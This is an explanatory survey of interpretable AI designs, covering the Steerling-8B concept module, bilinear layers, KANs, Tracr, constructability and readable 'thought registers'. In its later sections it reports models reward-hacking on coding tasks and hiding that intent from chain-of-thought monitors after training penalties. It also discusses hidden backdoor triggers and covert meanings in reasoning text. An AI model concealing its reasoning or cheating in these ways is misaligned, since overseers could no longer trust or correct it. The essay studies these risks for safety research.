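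The labels are noisy. Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate their relevance from 1 to 5, where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present". Concepts derived directly from the tags averaged 3.50, but those the smaller model assigned to new text averaged 2.94. The same language model had written the tags and named the concepts, so it might have rated them too generously. People who rated a sample of 50 chunks gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the model did, which is some reassurance that it did not.

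A language model can also give a convincing name to a cluster that means nothing to a person, so the team tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, it listed the words that were unusually common in text with that label, using the ratio

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

where P(w | c) is how often the word w appears in text labelled with the concept c, and P(w) is how often it appears overall. If "espresso" made up 0.2% of the words in text about coffee and 0.001% of all words, its lift would be 200. (These figures are invented too.)

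Nine annotators saw only the word lists and tried to name the concepts. They recognised a concept in 55% of responses, were unsure in 27%, and judged the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing who or what had written them. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 for the names of other concepts with similar labels.

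This is decent evidence that people can understand the names, at least when the underlying words form a concept. But the study tested the list of concepts, which the team made before any model existed, so it doesn't show whether Steerling-8B uses a concept the way its name suggests.

### How the concept module divides up an output score

Most of Steerling-8B is a transformer, which Madsen and colleagues call the backbone. It is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, one block after another, and can fill in the tokens within a block in any order. Training on hidden tokens also helps with a different kind of explanation, which measures how much each word of the input matters by comparing it with a hidden token. Inputs with hidden tokens were common in training, so the comparison doesn't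 rely on an unfamiliar kind of input.

For each token, the backbone produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary model would pass h straight to its output layer. Steerling-8B has a concept module in between, which divides h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, is a weighted sum of the named concepts. Each concept i has a fixed direction K_i, which is itself a list of 4,096 numbers, and an activation k_i between 0 and 1 that depends on the text:

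k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …

The unknown part, û, is a similar sum over about 100,000 concepts without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains.

The output layer has another list of numbers, W_y, for every token y the model can produce. To score a token, it multiplies the matching entries of h and W_y and adds up the results, written h·W_y. Multiplying and adding in this way keeps the three parts separate, so the score is

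ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

and a single named concept contributes k_i × (K_i·W_y). The table gives an invented example in which the model is choosing between two words.

| Part of the score | "espresso" | "tea" |
|---|---|---|
| "Coffee", activation 0.8 | +2.0 | −0.4 |
| "Italian cuisine", activation 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Unknown concepts | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| Residual | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Total | 3.8 | 1.8 |

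If these were the only two words available, the model would output "espresso" with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−2.0) ≈ 0.88. If someone sets the activation of "coffee" to 0 and changes nothing else, the totals become 1.8 for "espresso" and 2.2 for "tea", and the probability of "espresso" falls to about 0.40. They could have calculated this from the table before making the change.

The split is exact, as Guide Labs emphasises, because ε is defined as the part of h that the concepts don't account for. The three parts would therefore add up to h even if the concepts were meaningless. In the worst case, nearly all of the score would come from this residual. Madsen and colleagues recognise that the split would then be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous", and they use several extra losses to prevent this.

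The concept loss is more complicated than in the original design because Atlas labels whole chunks and doesn't identify which tokens express a concept. Training therefore combines the activations of the chunk's hidden tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

where k₁, k₂ and so on are now the activations of one concept at different tokens. For activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.78. A reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to account for as much as possible of what the named ones miss. An independence loss penalises overlap between the two groups, and training also randomly switches off some of the residual so that the model can't depend on it too heavily.

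After its main training, Steerling-8B had a "concept contribution" of 0.876. This is the share of the output scores, measured by absolute size, that comes from concepts rather than the residual. In the invented example, "espresso" would have a concept contribution of (2.5 + 0.9) / (2.5 + 0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 0.89. The measure counts known and unknown concepts together, so a model that relied almost entirely on unnamed concepts could score well.

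The low concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because it is an average over all 33,732 labels, and nearly all of them are absent from any given chunk. Atlas assigned roughly eight labels to each chunk of new text. A detector that ignored the text and gave every label the same probability, 8/33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0022.

Removing the residual would have automatically raised the concept contribution to 1. Guide Labs tried this with a smaller model, but performance fell so much that the team kept the residual.

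### Using the concepts to control the model

Guide Labs expected that people could steer the model by strengthening a concept's direction, because the model already contains one for every concept. Adebayo, the company's chief executive, says in the post *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised March 2026) that suppressing the responsible concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, and that this worked better than further training on 10,000 labelled examples.

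The more detailed results that Madsen and colleagues reported in August are mixed. They chose 72 concepts at random and had a language model score the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept, and again for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low. For comparison, they tried prompting, which means putting the concept's name and description in the prompt.

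| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After steering practice, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering made the concept more noticeable than prompting did, but produced much worse text. About a third of concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active however strongly the team pushed them. Madsen and colleagues attributed both problems to the model never having been trained with added concepts. They then trained it on text in which individual tokens had concept labels, which raised the combined score to about what prompting had achieved earlier.

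These failures matter for the joint argument because the team knew the name and direction of every concept it tried to add, yet adding a concept did not reliably have the intended effect. The simple arithmetic in the espresso example applies only to changes made inside the concept module. Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's direction to several layers of the backbone, and the remaining layers can then transform it or leave it unused.

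To suppress the concept "academic and commercial publishing", the team subtracted it from the output scores. This lowered the scores of words about publishing, but it also made words whose directions pointed the opposite way, such as "problem" and "breakpoints", more likely. The team fixed this by lowering only the scores that the concept had raised.

### What the module costs

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The main run covered 1.2 trillion of these and took about three weeks on 320 Nvidia A100 chips. The concept module accounts for about 4% of the parameters, so it adds far less to the compute needed to run the model than weight sparsity does.

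Madsen and colleagues trained four families of smaller models to test whether the concept module makes a model less capable, and whether this gets worse as models grow. Two families were ordinary language models that predict the next token, one with a concept module and one without. The other two were diffusion models, also with and without the module. They conclude that the module changes the relationship between compute and loss by a small, fixed amount for each type of model, and that the penalty does not grow with scale.

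Their fitted curves give this limited support. Ten times as much compute reduces the loss of the ordinary models by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For the diffusion models, the reductions are about 11% and 15%. The models with concepts catch up somewhat as they get larger. Madsen and colleagues suspect that this is partly an artefact, because every model has the same list of concepts. The concept module makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters, which puts that model at an unusual disadvantage.

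They also describe the study as spanning three orders of magnitude of compute, a thousandfold range, but the budgets they list for the four families run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of around 50. Steerling-8B, at 7.6 × 10²², extends the range considerably. Extrapolating from the small models gave a loss of 2.61 for it, fairly close to the actual 2.72, which is evidence that models of this kind improve predictably. But Steerling-8B has no counterpart without a concept module, so the result doesn't show how much the module worsens performance at 8 billion parameters.

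Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% and the other models averaged 57.8%. It beat LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B but was well behind newer models such as OLMo 2 7B, which averaged 67.3%. The gap was wider after the models were further trained to follow instructions. Steerling-8B then averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, and the five models it was compared with averaged 45.4%.

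Some of the difference must come from compute and training data, so these comparisons can't isolate the concept module's effect on performance. They show that a model with one can be reasonably capable. But none of the models compared is close to the 2026 frontier, so the claim that a frontier model could have such a module is an extrapolation.

Madsen and colleagues also report that larger models are easier to understand, because all four of their interpretability measures improved with compute. But the trend did not hold during Steerling-8B's instruction training. The independence loss, which increases as known and unknown concepts overlap more, rose from 1.55 to 2.86, while other measures improved slightly.

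Guide Labs built the model, chose the measures and ran the tests behind all of these results. The model's weights are public, so other researchers can independently check many of the claims.

### The backbone remains opaque

The concept module explains how a set of concepts turns into an output score, but not why the backbone, which contains the great majority of the parameters, activated those concepts. Apart from its block-based attention, the backbone is an ordinary transformer, with the same difficulties of superposition and circuits as other transformers. Madsen and colleagues accept this. They call their kind of interpretability "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries", and do not claim that people can understand every neuron or attention head.

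Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the model wrongly answers yes. The concept module might show that "pharmacology" and "reassuring tone" contributed most to the answer. But the backbone could have activated these concepts because it got a study's findings wrong, because the user seemed to want reassurance, or because similar questions in the training data usually had the answer yes. To predict when the model will repeat the mistake, a developer would need to know which of these was the cause.

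The choice of concepts makes this harder, because almost all the labels describe the topic of a text and very few describe what a model might be doing, such as guessing or trying to mislead. The module also offers little protection against a hidden trigger like the one in Filan's RSA-2048 example. The backbone could check for the trigger, and the concept activations would look normal until the trigger appeared.

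Adebayo writes that Guide Labs can also trace which training documents "drove" a given output. However, the method that Madsen and colleagues describe only looks for training text that the model represents in a similar way, and they explicitly do not claim that this text caused the output. Testing that would require estimating how the model would have behaved without the text, which they consider impractical at this scale.

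### When a concept carries more than its name

A concept's activation may carry information that its name doesn't cover, a problem called concept leakage. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a concept called "sports" also encodes gender.

An activation can carry this extra information because it can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "sports" has an activation of 0.70 in reports of men's matches and 0.75 in reports of women's matches. Both values mean that the text is about sports. But if the concept adds 10 times its activation to the score of "she", the difference of 0.05 raises that score by 0.5, which makes "she" about 65% more likely relative to a word that the concept doesn't affect. The split would still be exact, and it would correctly predict what happens if someone changes the activation. But a person reading it would see only "sports" and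 have no reason to suspect that gender was involved.

Leakage can arise because the prediction loss rewards any activation that helps to predict the text, whether or not it matches the concept's name. Koh and colleagues' way to prevent this was to train the concept detector separately and give the rest of the model the correct labels. A finished language model has no correct labels to work from, so Guide Labs phased them out during training. The output layer always received the correct concepts at first, and received them half the time by the end of pretraining. By the end of the next stage it relied entirely on the model's own activations, so the prediction loss could then influence all of them.

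The evidence on whether this caused leakage in Steerling-8B is indirect. In trials with a smaller model, concepts matched their names less well when the output layer was given the correct concepts less than half the time, and leakage might have that effect. In the full model, the match did not get worse. A language model rated it 3.73 out of 5 after pretraining and 3.77 after the next stage.

However, this rating is based only on the tokens that a concept's direction makes more likely. That direction is fixed, but leakage happens in the activation, which varies from text to text. The "sports" concept could promote all the right words and still have a slightly higher activation for women's matches. A better test would check whether, across many passages with the same "sports" label, the size of the activation predicts the players' gender.

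The unknown concepts could also duplicate information from the named ones, in which case suppressing a named concept would not fully remove it. The independence loss penalises only linear overlap, where one quantity tends to rise or fall in proportion to another. If k is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and u is always k², the two have no linear overlap, even though k determines u. Madsen and colleagues argue that a linear measure is right because the output layer only adds the parts together. That is reasonable for dividing up an output score, but it doesn't guarantee that the unknown concepts contain no information about a named concept such as coffee.

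### A stricter standard for concept models

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements that a model should meet so that a person with limited time can understand it. Each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the person. The concepts must fully determine the output, so that changing anything else about the input makes no difference. The model must also combine the concepts simply enough for the person to follow, so a rule with a thousand conditions, for example, would not qualify.

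Steerling-8B does not meet the condition that named concepts determine the output, because unknown concepts and the residual also affect it. It also falls somewhat short on simplicity. Guide Labs limited the module to the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones for each token, but 160 contributions are still a lot to read for one token.

Barbiero and colleagues claim that a model can satisfy all their conditions without losing any capability. They report that language models they built to this standard matched equivalent opaque ones, and conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Guide Labs, however, found that removing the residual made its smaller model noticeably worse. The two results are compatible if the loss came from how Guide Labs built its module. But none of the three conditions requires the step from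 input to concepts to be readable, so a model could meet them all and still compute its concepts in a network that nobody understands.

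## Readable formulas, narrow experts, hand-written programs and text

A concept module leaves most of the network unreadable, so other researchers have tried to make more of the computation readable. They have used formulas that people can analyse on paper, neurons and experts with narrow jobs, ordinary program code, and English text. Gao and colleagues point out in their April 2026 survey of interpretable designs that researchers have tested most such designs only at small or moderate scale.

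### Layers made of products

The neuron layers of an ordinary transformer are hard to read from their weights. A neuron that turns negative sums into zero is on for some inputs and off for others, so researchers usually have to run the network on many examples to learn what it does. A bilinear layer has no such on-off step. For each neuron, it computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them:

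g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

W and V are weight matrices, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Most current language models already use a similar layer, often SwiGLU, which applies a nonlinear function to one of the two sums before the multiplication. Without that function, every output is a sum of products of two inputs, such as 0.3x₁x₂ − 1.2x₂x₅, and anyone with the weights can calculate the coefficients.

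Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used standard linear algebra to simplify these sums. For any output they choose to study, they can rewrite the whole expression exactly as

output = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each v is a pattern over the inputs, called an eigenvector, and its λ is a number giving the pattern's strength. The patterns contribute separately, so if only a few λs are large, a person can look at those patterns and ignore the rest.

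The product of two inputs is the simplest case:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the two squares cancel and the output is 0. If both are 1, the output is 1, so the layer detects the combination.

Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this in a language model with 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories. When the current word is "not" and the text would otherwise lead towards words like "bad", the circuit makes words like "good" more likely. One of its patterns has a large positive λ (0.62) and another has a large negative λ (−0.66). The "bad" features alone activate both patterns about equally, so their effects cancel, but adding "not" strongly activates the positive one. These two patterns alone approximate the output feature fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66. The team says it cherry-picked this example.

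The image results are better evidence that reading the weights can reveal a fault. The team trained a single-layer bilinear network to recognise handwritten digits. In a version trained without protection against overfitting, the main patterns in the weights included pixels at the outer edge of the image, which are almost always blank. The team used this to work out, without running the network, a faint pattern on those edge pixels that made it misread digits. Inspecting the bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model was likewise enough to predict a failure.

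Bilinear layers reduce training efficiency less than sparse weights do. In a test on models of about 30 million parameters, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU after training on the same text. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes through the text to reach the bilinear model's loss. But bilinear layers run slightly faster, and with equal training time the losses were 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.336 for SwiGLU. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, a post on models with 500 million parameters, reports that the bilinear kind needed about 4% more text to match the ordinary kind. Allowing for the test's weaknesses, the post's author guesses that the true figure is between 15% worse and 10% better. The difference may depend on the task, since *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*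 (2025) reports that bilinear layers lag behind the best gated layers in some scenarios.

The largest model in these experiments is TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. Pearce and colleagues converted it from an ordinary SwiGLU model to a bilinear one by gradually flattening the curve in its layers over 120 million tokens of further training. After another 280 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training with its curve intact. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) states that developers have to train a bilinear model from scratch, because deployed models use gated layers. The TinyLlama result suggests that conversion could also work, although the team tried only one schedule and no larger model.

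The method becomes much harder to use in deep networks. One bilinear layer produces products of two inputs, a second produces products of up to four, and twelve layers produce products of up to 2¹² = 4,096. According to a comment under *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, expanding a whole model into such terms would fail because their number grows exponentially. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) offers a partial workaround in which researchers store the model layer by layer and still calculate some properties of the whole, such as how similar two networks are, without writing out every term. This is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't provide a readable account of what either one does.

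Deep models also have no obvious list of outputs to study. The digit classifier's outputs are the ten digits, but in the middle of a language model Pearce and colleagues had to take features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into features. This brings back some of the problems of explaining a network after training. When the team trained an autoencoder for 16 times as long, the average correlation between its features and their two-pattern approximations rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while its usual quality scores barely changed. Someone checking only those scores would not have known that the first set of features described the layer much less well.

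### A curve on every connection

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, has a learned curve on each connection where an ordinary network has a single weight. Its units simply add up what arrives. Unlike an additive model, it has more than one layer of curves and can therefore represent interactions between inputs. The basic form, with two layers, is

f(x) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) )

Each φ is a curve applied to one input, the inner sum adds their outputs, and each Φ is another curve applied to that sum. Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s that this form can represent any continuous function of several inputs over a bounded range.

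For example, a KAN can multiply two numbers using only curves and addition:

xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²)

One unit in the middle adds x and y, and another adds their squares. One final curve squares the first sum and halves the result, and the other multiplies the second sum by −½. For 3 and 4, this gives 49/2 − 25/2 = 12. A person who plotted all the curves would see only straight lines and parabolas, and could write down the formula. Gao and colleagues say researchers can sometimes reduce a trained KAN to a short formula this way.

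But the number of curves grows quickly with the size of the network. *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) describes a KAN with 784 inputs, 128 units in the middle and 10 outputs. It is tiny by modern standards, but it has 784 × 128 + 128 × 10 = 101,632 curves. A person could plot any one of them, but there are too many to study them all. Processing one input also takes this KAN over 52.9 million arithmetic operations, compared with 1.63 million for an ordinary network with about the same number of parameters.

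Early enthusiasm about KANs depended partly on comparisons that did not control for such differences. In *KAN or MLP*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) compared networks with the same number of parameters or operations and found that KANs did better only at representing mathematical formulas. Ordinary networks generally did better at other tasks, including vision, language and audio. When they gave an ordinary network B-splines, the smooth curves built from short pieces that KANs use, it matched or beat the KAN on formulas too. So the KAN's advantage seems to have come from the type of curve rather than from putting a curve on every connection.

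Later comparisons are more mixed. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports that a KAN was more accurate on 9 of 12 sets of structured data, such as tables. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) reports that the ordinary network was slightly but consistently better at predicting airflow, though the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster.

Some of the disagreement comes from which networks KANs are compared with. In a physics test where the aim was to minimise energy, *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) found that a KAN reached an energy 9 × 10⁻⁴ lower than an ordinary network with default settings. Against a well-tuned ordinary network, the gap was below 10⁻⁴, and which one did better depended on whether training was limited by passes through the data or by time. KANs look useful for scientific problems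 with few inputs, especially when the aim is to find a formula. There is little reason so far to expect them to work for large language models. Gao and colleagues cite evidence that as the model or its number of inputs grows, KANs become computationally demanding, unstable in training and less accurate than ordinary networks.

### Neurons and experts with one job

Formulas make a layer's arithmetic readable, but its inputs may still be features in superposition. In 2022 Anthropic tried to reduce superposition by changing the activation function. Its softmax linear unit makes the neurons in a layer compete:

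SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + …)

The fraction is the neuron's share of the total, and it favours the largest values. If four neurons receive 4, 1, 1 and 1, their outputs are about 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. If all four receive 4, each outputs only 1. A feature represented by one neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over four neurons becomes much weaker. This creates an incentive during training to put each feature in its own neuron.

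The new function worked to some extent. In blind comparisons, people could find a plausible meaning for considerably more neurons than in ordinary models. But the function hurt performance until Anthropic added a step that rescaled the layer's output. Rescaling can make small activations large again, so features spread over many neurons could still get through. Anthropic concluded that the design might be making some features easier to see while hiding others more deeply. That would be bad for safety if a dangerous behaviour depended on the hidden features, and counting readable neurons would not reveal the problem.

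A mixture of experts is another way to separate features. Developers split a neuron layer into blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. They originally did this to save computation, since most experts stay idle for any given token. Gao and colleagues note that developers usually train the routers to spread work evenly, not to make the experts meaningful to people.

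The experts may be more readable anyway. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes tests with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from a model's neurons. If a concept is spread over many neurons, a probe given only one should do badly and improve as it is given more. That happened with dense models, but in mixture-of-experts models a probe given one neuron was often almost as good as a probe given many. This is encouraging because developers want mixture-of-experts models for other reasons. However, a probe can show that a neuron's activity correlates with a concept, but not that the model uses the neuron to represent it.

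Monet, which Park and colleagues presented in 2025, was designed to be readable and has far more experts. Storing hundreds of thousands of separate experts in every layer would take too much memory, so Monet builds them by combining shared parts. For example, a layer that stores 500 first halves and 500 second halves can combine them into 250,000 experts. Having so many experts is meant to let each one specialise in a single feature. A related design, MoE-X, keeps larger experts but uses a hard threshold that sets many of their activations to zero.

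However, a model with more experts depends more heavily on its router, which Gao and colleagues warn may send too much work to some experts and leave others almost unused. They also count Monet among the designs tested only at small or moderate scale. Even if every expert had one clear meaning, a person who spent a minute on each would need about two working years to review a single layer of 250,000 experts. As with Leong's labels, they would still need to work out how the parts combine.

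### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind built Tracr, a compiler that turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Nobody has to discover what such a network does, because every weight comes from a known line of code.

Their main example calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". The program marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it is not, then averages the marks up to the current position:

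| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler lists the program's operations and works out the values each one could produce. It turns operations on a single position, such as the marking, into neuron layers, and operations that move information between positions into attention heads. Here an attention head does the averaging, much as in the bracket circuit. Each variable has its own place in the residual stream, which in this example is a list of 14 numbers. Twelve describe the input, one holds the mark and one the average.

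Lindner and colleagues used Tracr to compile programs that sort numbers and check whether brackets balance, but they expect nobody will ever compile a full language model. Someone would first have to write the program by hand, and nobody knows how to write one that uses language as well as a trained model does. The programming language behind Tracr is also too limited. It gives definite answers, whereas a language model gives a probability for every possible next token. Attention in Tracr's language can also only include a position or ignore it.

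Compiled models are also wasteful, because every variable keeps its own space in all the layers. To compress them, the team froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix to represent the residual stream with fewer numbers, with a penalty if any layer's output changed. The letter-counting model still worked with 6 numbers instead of 14. When the team compressed it to 8, the model dropped information the task didn't require and stored some of the rest in superposition.

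The sorting model remained almost perfectly accurate after compression, but it no longer followed its program exactly. The original model used a separate slot for each possible position in the sorted list, whereas the compressed one seemed to represent the position as a single number. The outputs of its layers had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, on a scale where 1 is identical. Training a readable program to make it efficient can therefore change its method while leaving its answers the same, even with a small amount of training and a penalty for changing the computation.

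Researchers use Tracr mainly to test other interpretability methods. They can apply a method to a compiled model and compare the resulting explanation with the program it was compiled from. Lindner and colleagues call passing this test a minimum requirement, since a method might succeed on these unusually tidy networks and fail on trained ones.

### Language models as programmers

Under a proposal called constructability, language models would write an AI as ordinary code, a piece at a time, and people and automated tests would check each change before it is accepted. The finished system would avoid large neural networks, though small trained ones could remain for narrow jobs, such as detecting edges in a picture. The aim is a collection of limited tools, such as a robot that loads a dishwasher and has no code to do anything dangerous.

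The plan also divides the two halves of the joint proposal in an unusual way. The AI that writes the code would still be an opaque neural network, so its developers would keep it isolated and release only the program, once people had audited it. The network would never have to leave isolation, provided that the audit could catch anything harmful the network had written into the code.

An obvious objection to plain code is that, despite decades of work by programmers, it has not matched learned models at tasks such as recognising images, playing Go or using language. Constructability's supporters reply that human programmers are slow and few, whereas language models could soon do the equivalent of millions of years of programming. They cite the chess engine Stockfish, which used no deep learning before 2020. Its rating rose by more than 700 points while its code stayed about the same length.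 Under the usual rating formula, a 700-point lead gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^−1.75) ≈ 98% against the older version.

Stockfish's readable code became superhuman at chess, which has exact rules and lets a program search through possible moves. Writing down what makes a picture a flower or a sentence natural is much harder. The supporters built a small prototype to recognise one kind of flower. They trained separate small networks to detect petals and the disk at the centre, then combined them in a structure that people could read. The prototype scored less than 80% on a test where guessing would score 50%. An ordinary network of roughly similar size scored 92%.

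They also estimate that a very capable system might need about 100 million lines of code, roughly as many as Apple's desktop operating system. At ten lines a minute, one reviewer working 2,000 hours a year would take about 83 years to read it all. Other AI systems could help, but then people would have to trust those systems as well as the one that wrote the code. Even code that is readable line by line can hide malicious behaviour. Programmers have held contests for writing such code, and a critic of constructability argued that guarding against it would mean finding every bug. The supporters assume for now that the AI writing the code will not try hard to deceive them, although an audit matters most when it does.

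Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes a different response to the weakness of hand-written systems, which is to keep training models but use interpretability tools to control what they learn from each example. A model trained on maths solutions written in the style of a pirate will learn both the maths and the style, but a developer may want only the maths. Goodfire says that deleting the "pirate" part of each update fails because the model learns the style another way, and that other algorithms can avoid this. This approach would give developers more control than ordinary training without requiring them to write the program by hand. But they could control only what their tools can identify, and Goodfire acknowledges that the tools still need a lot of work.

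### Thinking in English

*AI Transparency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes making an AI's thoughts readable by forcing them through short pieces of English. It starts with a thought experiment in which you can read someone's mind faster than they can think and stop them at the press of a button. They could not carry out a plan to harm you, because they would first have to decide to do it and then consider and reject methods, and you would see the plan long before it was complete.

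The AI would have a few "thought registers", each holding a few kilobits of text. At every step, a neural network would read the registers and write new text into them. Only the text in the registers would pass to the next step, and a person would read it and approve each step. A register of 4 kilobits holds about 500 characters, or around 80 words, at the usual 8 bits per character. By comparison, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each carries about 65 kilobits for every token.

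The post gives no test results. Its author estimates that a good team could build a reasonably capable version within a year, perhaps by modifying an existing language model, and discusses several ways it could go wrong:

- The restriction might make the AI less capable. The author thinks the loss could be small, and that short registers might even help the model to generalise.
- Training might turn the English into gibberish. The author would add a training loss that rewards readable language.
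- The text might have a second meaning that only the AI understands. The author thinks this is unlikely, because developers would choose a training process that gives the AI no incentive to do it.
- The network might form a dangerous plan within a single step. The author would train it to need several steps for any competent plan.

The last two answers are weak. A reader asked whether the AI might learn to give ordinary English sentences arbitrary meanings. A training loss can test whether a sentence is grammatical and natural, but not whether the network uses it in its ordinary sense. As for planning in one step, the network between the registers is as opaque as any other, and a more capable network can do more in each step. The author accepts that the design would not guarantee safety.

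Many deployed language models already write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have tested how far that text can be trusted. In 2025 Anthropic put hints to the answers into test questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. OpenAI found the same year that reading a model's reasoning caught much more cheating on programming tasks than watching its actions alone. But when OpenAI penalised the model in training for reasoning about cheating, it learned to leave its intentions out of the text and often kept cheating. Other tests suggested that the reasoning reveals more when a model can't do the task without writing it out. Gao and colleagues still listed the problem as open in 2026, warning that a model's explanation may sound plausible without representing how it reached its answer.

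These results apply only partly to thought registers. Deployed models can pass information from one token to the next through their internal activations as well as their text, so they can leave things out of the text and still use them later. The registers would prevent this, making a long plan harder to hide. But OpenAI's experiment suggests that developers could not safely train the AI against bad thoughts they found in the registers. If they did, the AI might learn to write harmless-looking thoughts instead, and the person at the stop button would have less warning.

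## Whether understood parts make a predictable whole

All these designs make some parts of a network readable. The joint argument also depends on the assumption that people who can read the parts can predict the whole. Engineers often make such predictions. Nobody could follow all of a laptop's billions of transistors while it loads a web page. Its makers can still predict what it will do, because some know how transistors make up a logic gate, others how gates make up a processor, and others how a processor runs a program. Each group can rely on the level below without examining it.

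### Building a network up, or opening a finished one

In the discussion under Filan's 2020 post, the commenter who had checked his decision-tree evidence used laptops as an argument against him. The commenter had a lot of training in computer science but admitted to not understanding mechanistically how a laptop works, even though people design laptops to be understood and write good teaching materials about them. Neural networks have neither advantage. Filan replied that only the developers need to understand a system, and that no single developer has to understand all of it. They need a fairly complete account of its medium-sized subsystems and of how these combine. He thought that, for a laptop, they could treat whatever the account leaves out as a small rate of random error.

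Another participant pointed out that people developed laptops gradually over many years. This exposed a misunderstanding about Filan's proposal. Developers could build a few small network modules, understand them, use them to build larger modules, and continue until they had an AGI. The commenter agreed that this would make a network as transparent to its developers as a laptop is to its makers. But the commenter had thought Filan meant that developers would train the whole network at once, with some pressure towards modular structure, and study it afterwards. That would be more like trying to understand a laptop that "fell out of the sky one day" before anyone had made one.

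A network built from understood modules would probably perform much worse than one trained end to end, because end-to-end training lets every part adapt to all the others. The commenter suggested a compromise in which developers train a moderately capable network end to end, work out what its modules do, and reuse them in a more capable one. So far, researchers have mostly relied on end-to-end training, which makes networks harder to understand. OpenAI's sparse transformers and Steerling-8B both learned most of their structure this way, and only Tracr and constructability build up from known pieces.

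The two also disagreed about cost. The commenter estimated that researchers had spent about ten person-years understanding a single image classifier. At $250,000 a year, that comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the roughly $50 it cost to train the network. Filan expected later networks to be much cheaper to understand, because researchers had learned what to look for. He also suggested retraining each module to fit the developers' account of it more closely. He hoped any remaining errors would then be unrelated to each other and make the system somewhat worse at its job without causing a catastrophe. The commenter doubted this would work well, guessing that such accounts leave things out because no simple account is exact.

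### Wentworth's and Byrnes's objections

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that a system made of interpretable parts is not necessarily interpretable. He knows how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to write a compiler for a language such as Python, and how to program and train a neural network. He understands all these pieces and how they connect, but not what goes on inside the trained network. Safe parts don't guarantee a safe system either. Someone could confirm that every logic gate in a computer is working correctly while the computer runs a malicious program.

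Wentworth recognises that nobody proposes to make AI safe by inspecting transistors. But people talk about hiring ten thousand researchers to interpret one small circuit each, and he thinks the problem gets worse as the number of pieces grows.

One reply is that engineers can choose to combine readable pieces into a readable whole, though nobody expects this to happen automatically, and that they have built some enormously complicated systems this way. The person who replied was more worried that equally powerful unreadable systems might be much easier to build. Another reader questioned whether people understand those complicated systems well enough to guarantee anything about them.

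A large collection of parts can stay predictable if the parts affect each other only through a few well-understood connections. A transformer is poorly suited to this because all its layers read from and write to the same residual stream. Sparse weights help by removing most of the connections, which is probably why researchers could use the bracket circuit to predict a failure in the full model, though each circuit took about a day's work.

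Wentworth's chain of understanding breaks at the learned weights, which nobody wrote. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this will happen whatever units a system is built from. In machine learning, people write and can read the procedures for learning and for using what has been learned, but they can't read the learned information itself, whether it consists of neurons, lines of code or boxes in a diagram.

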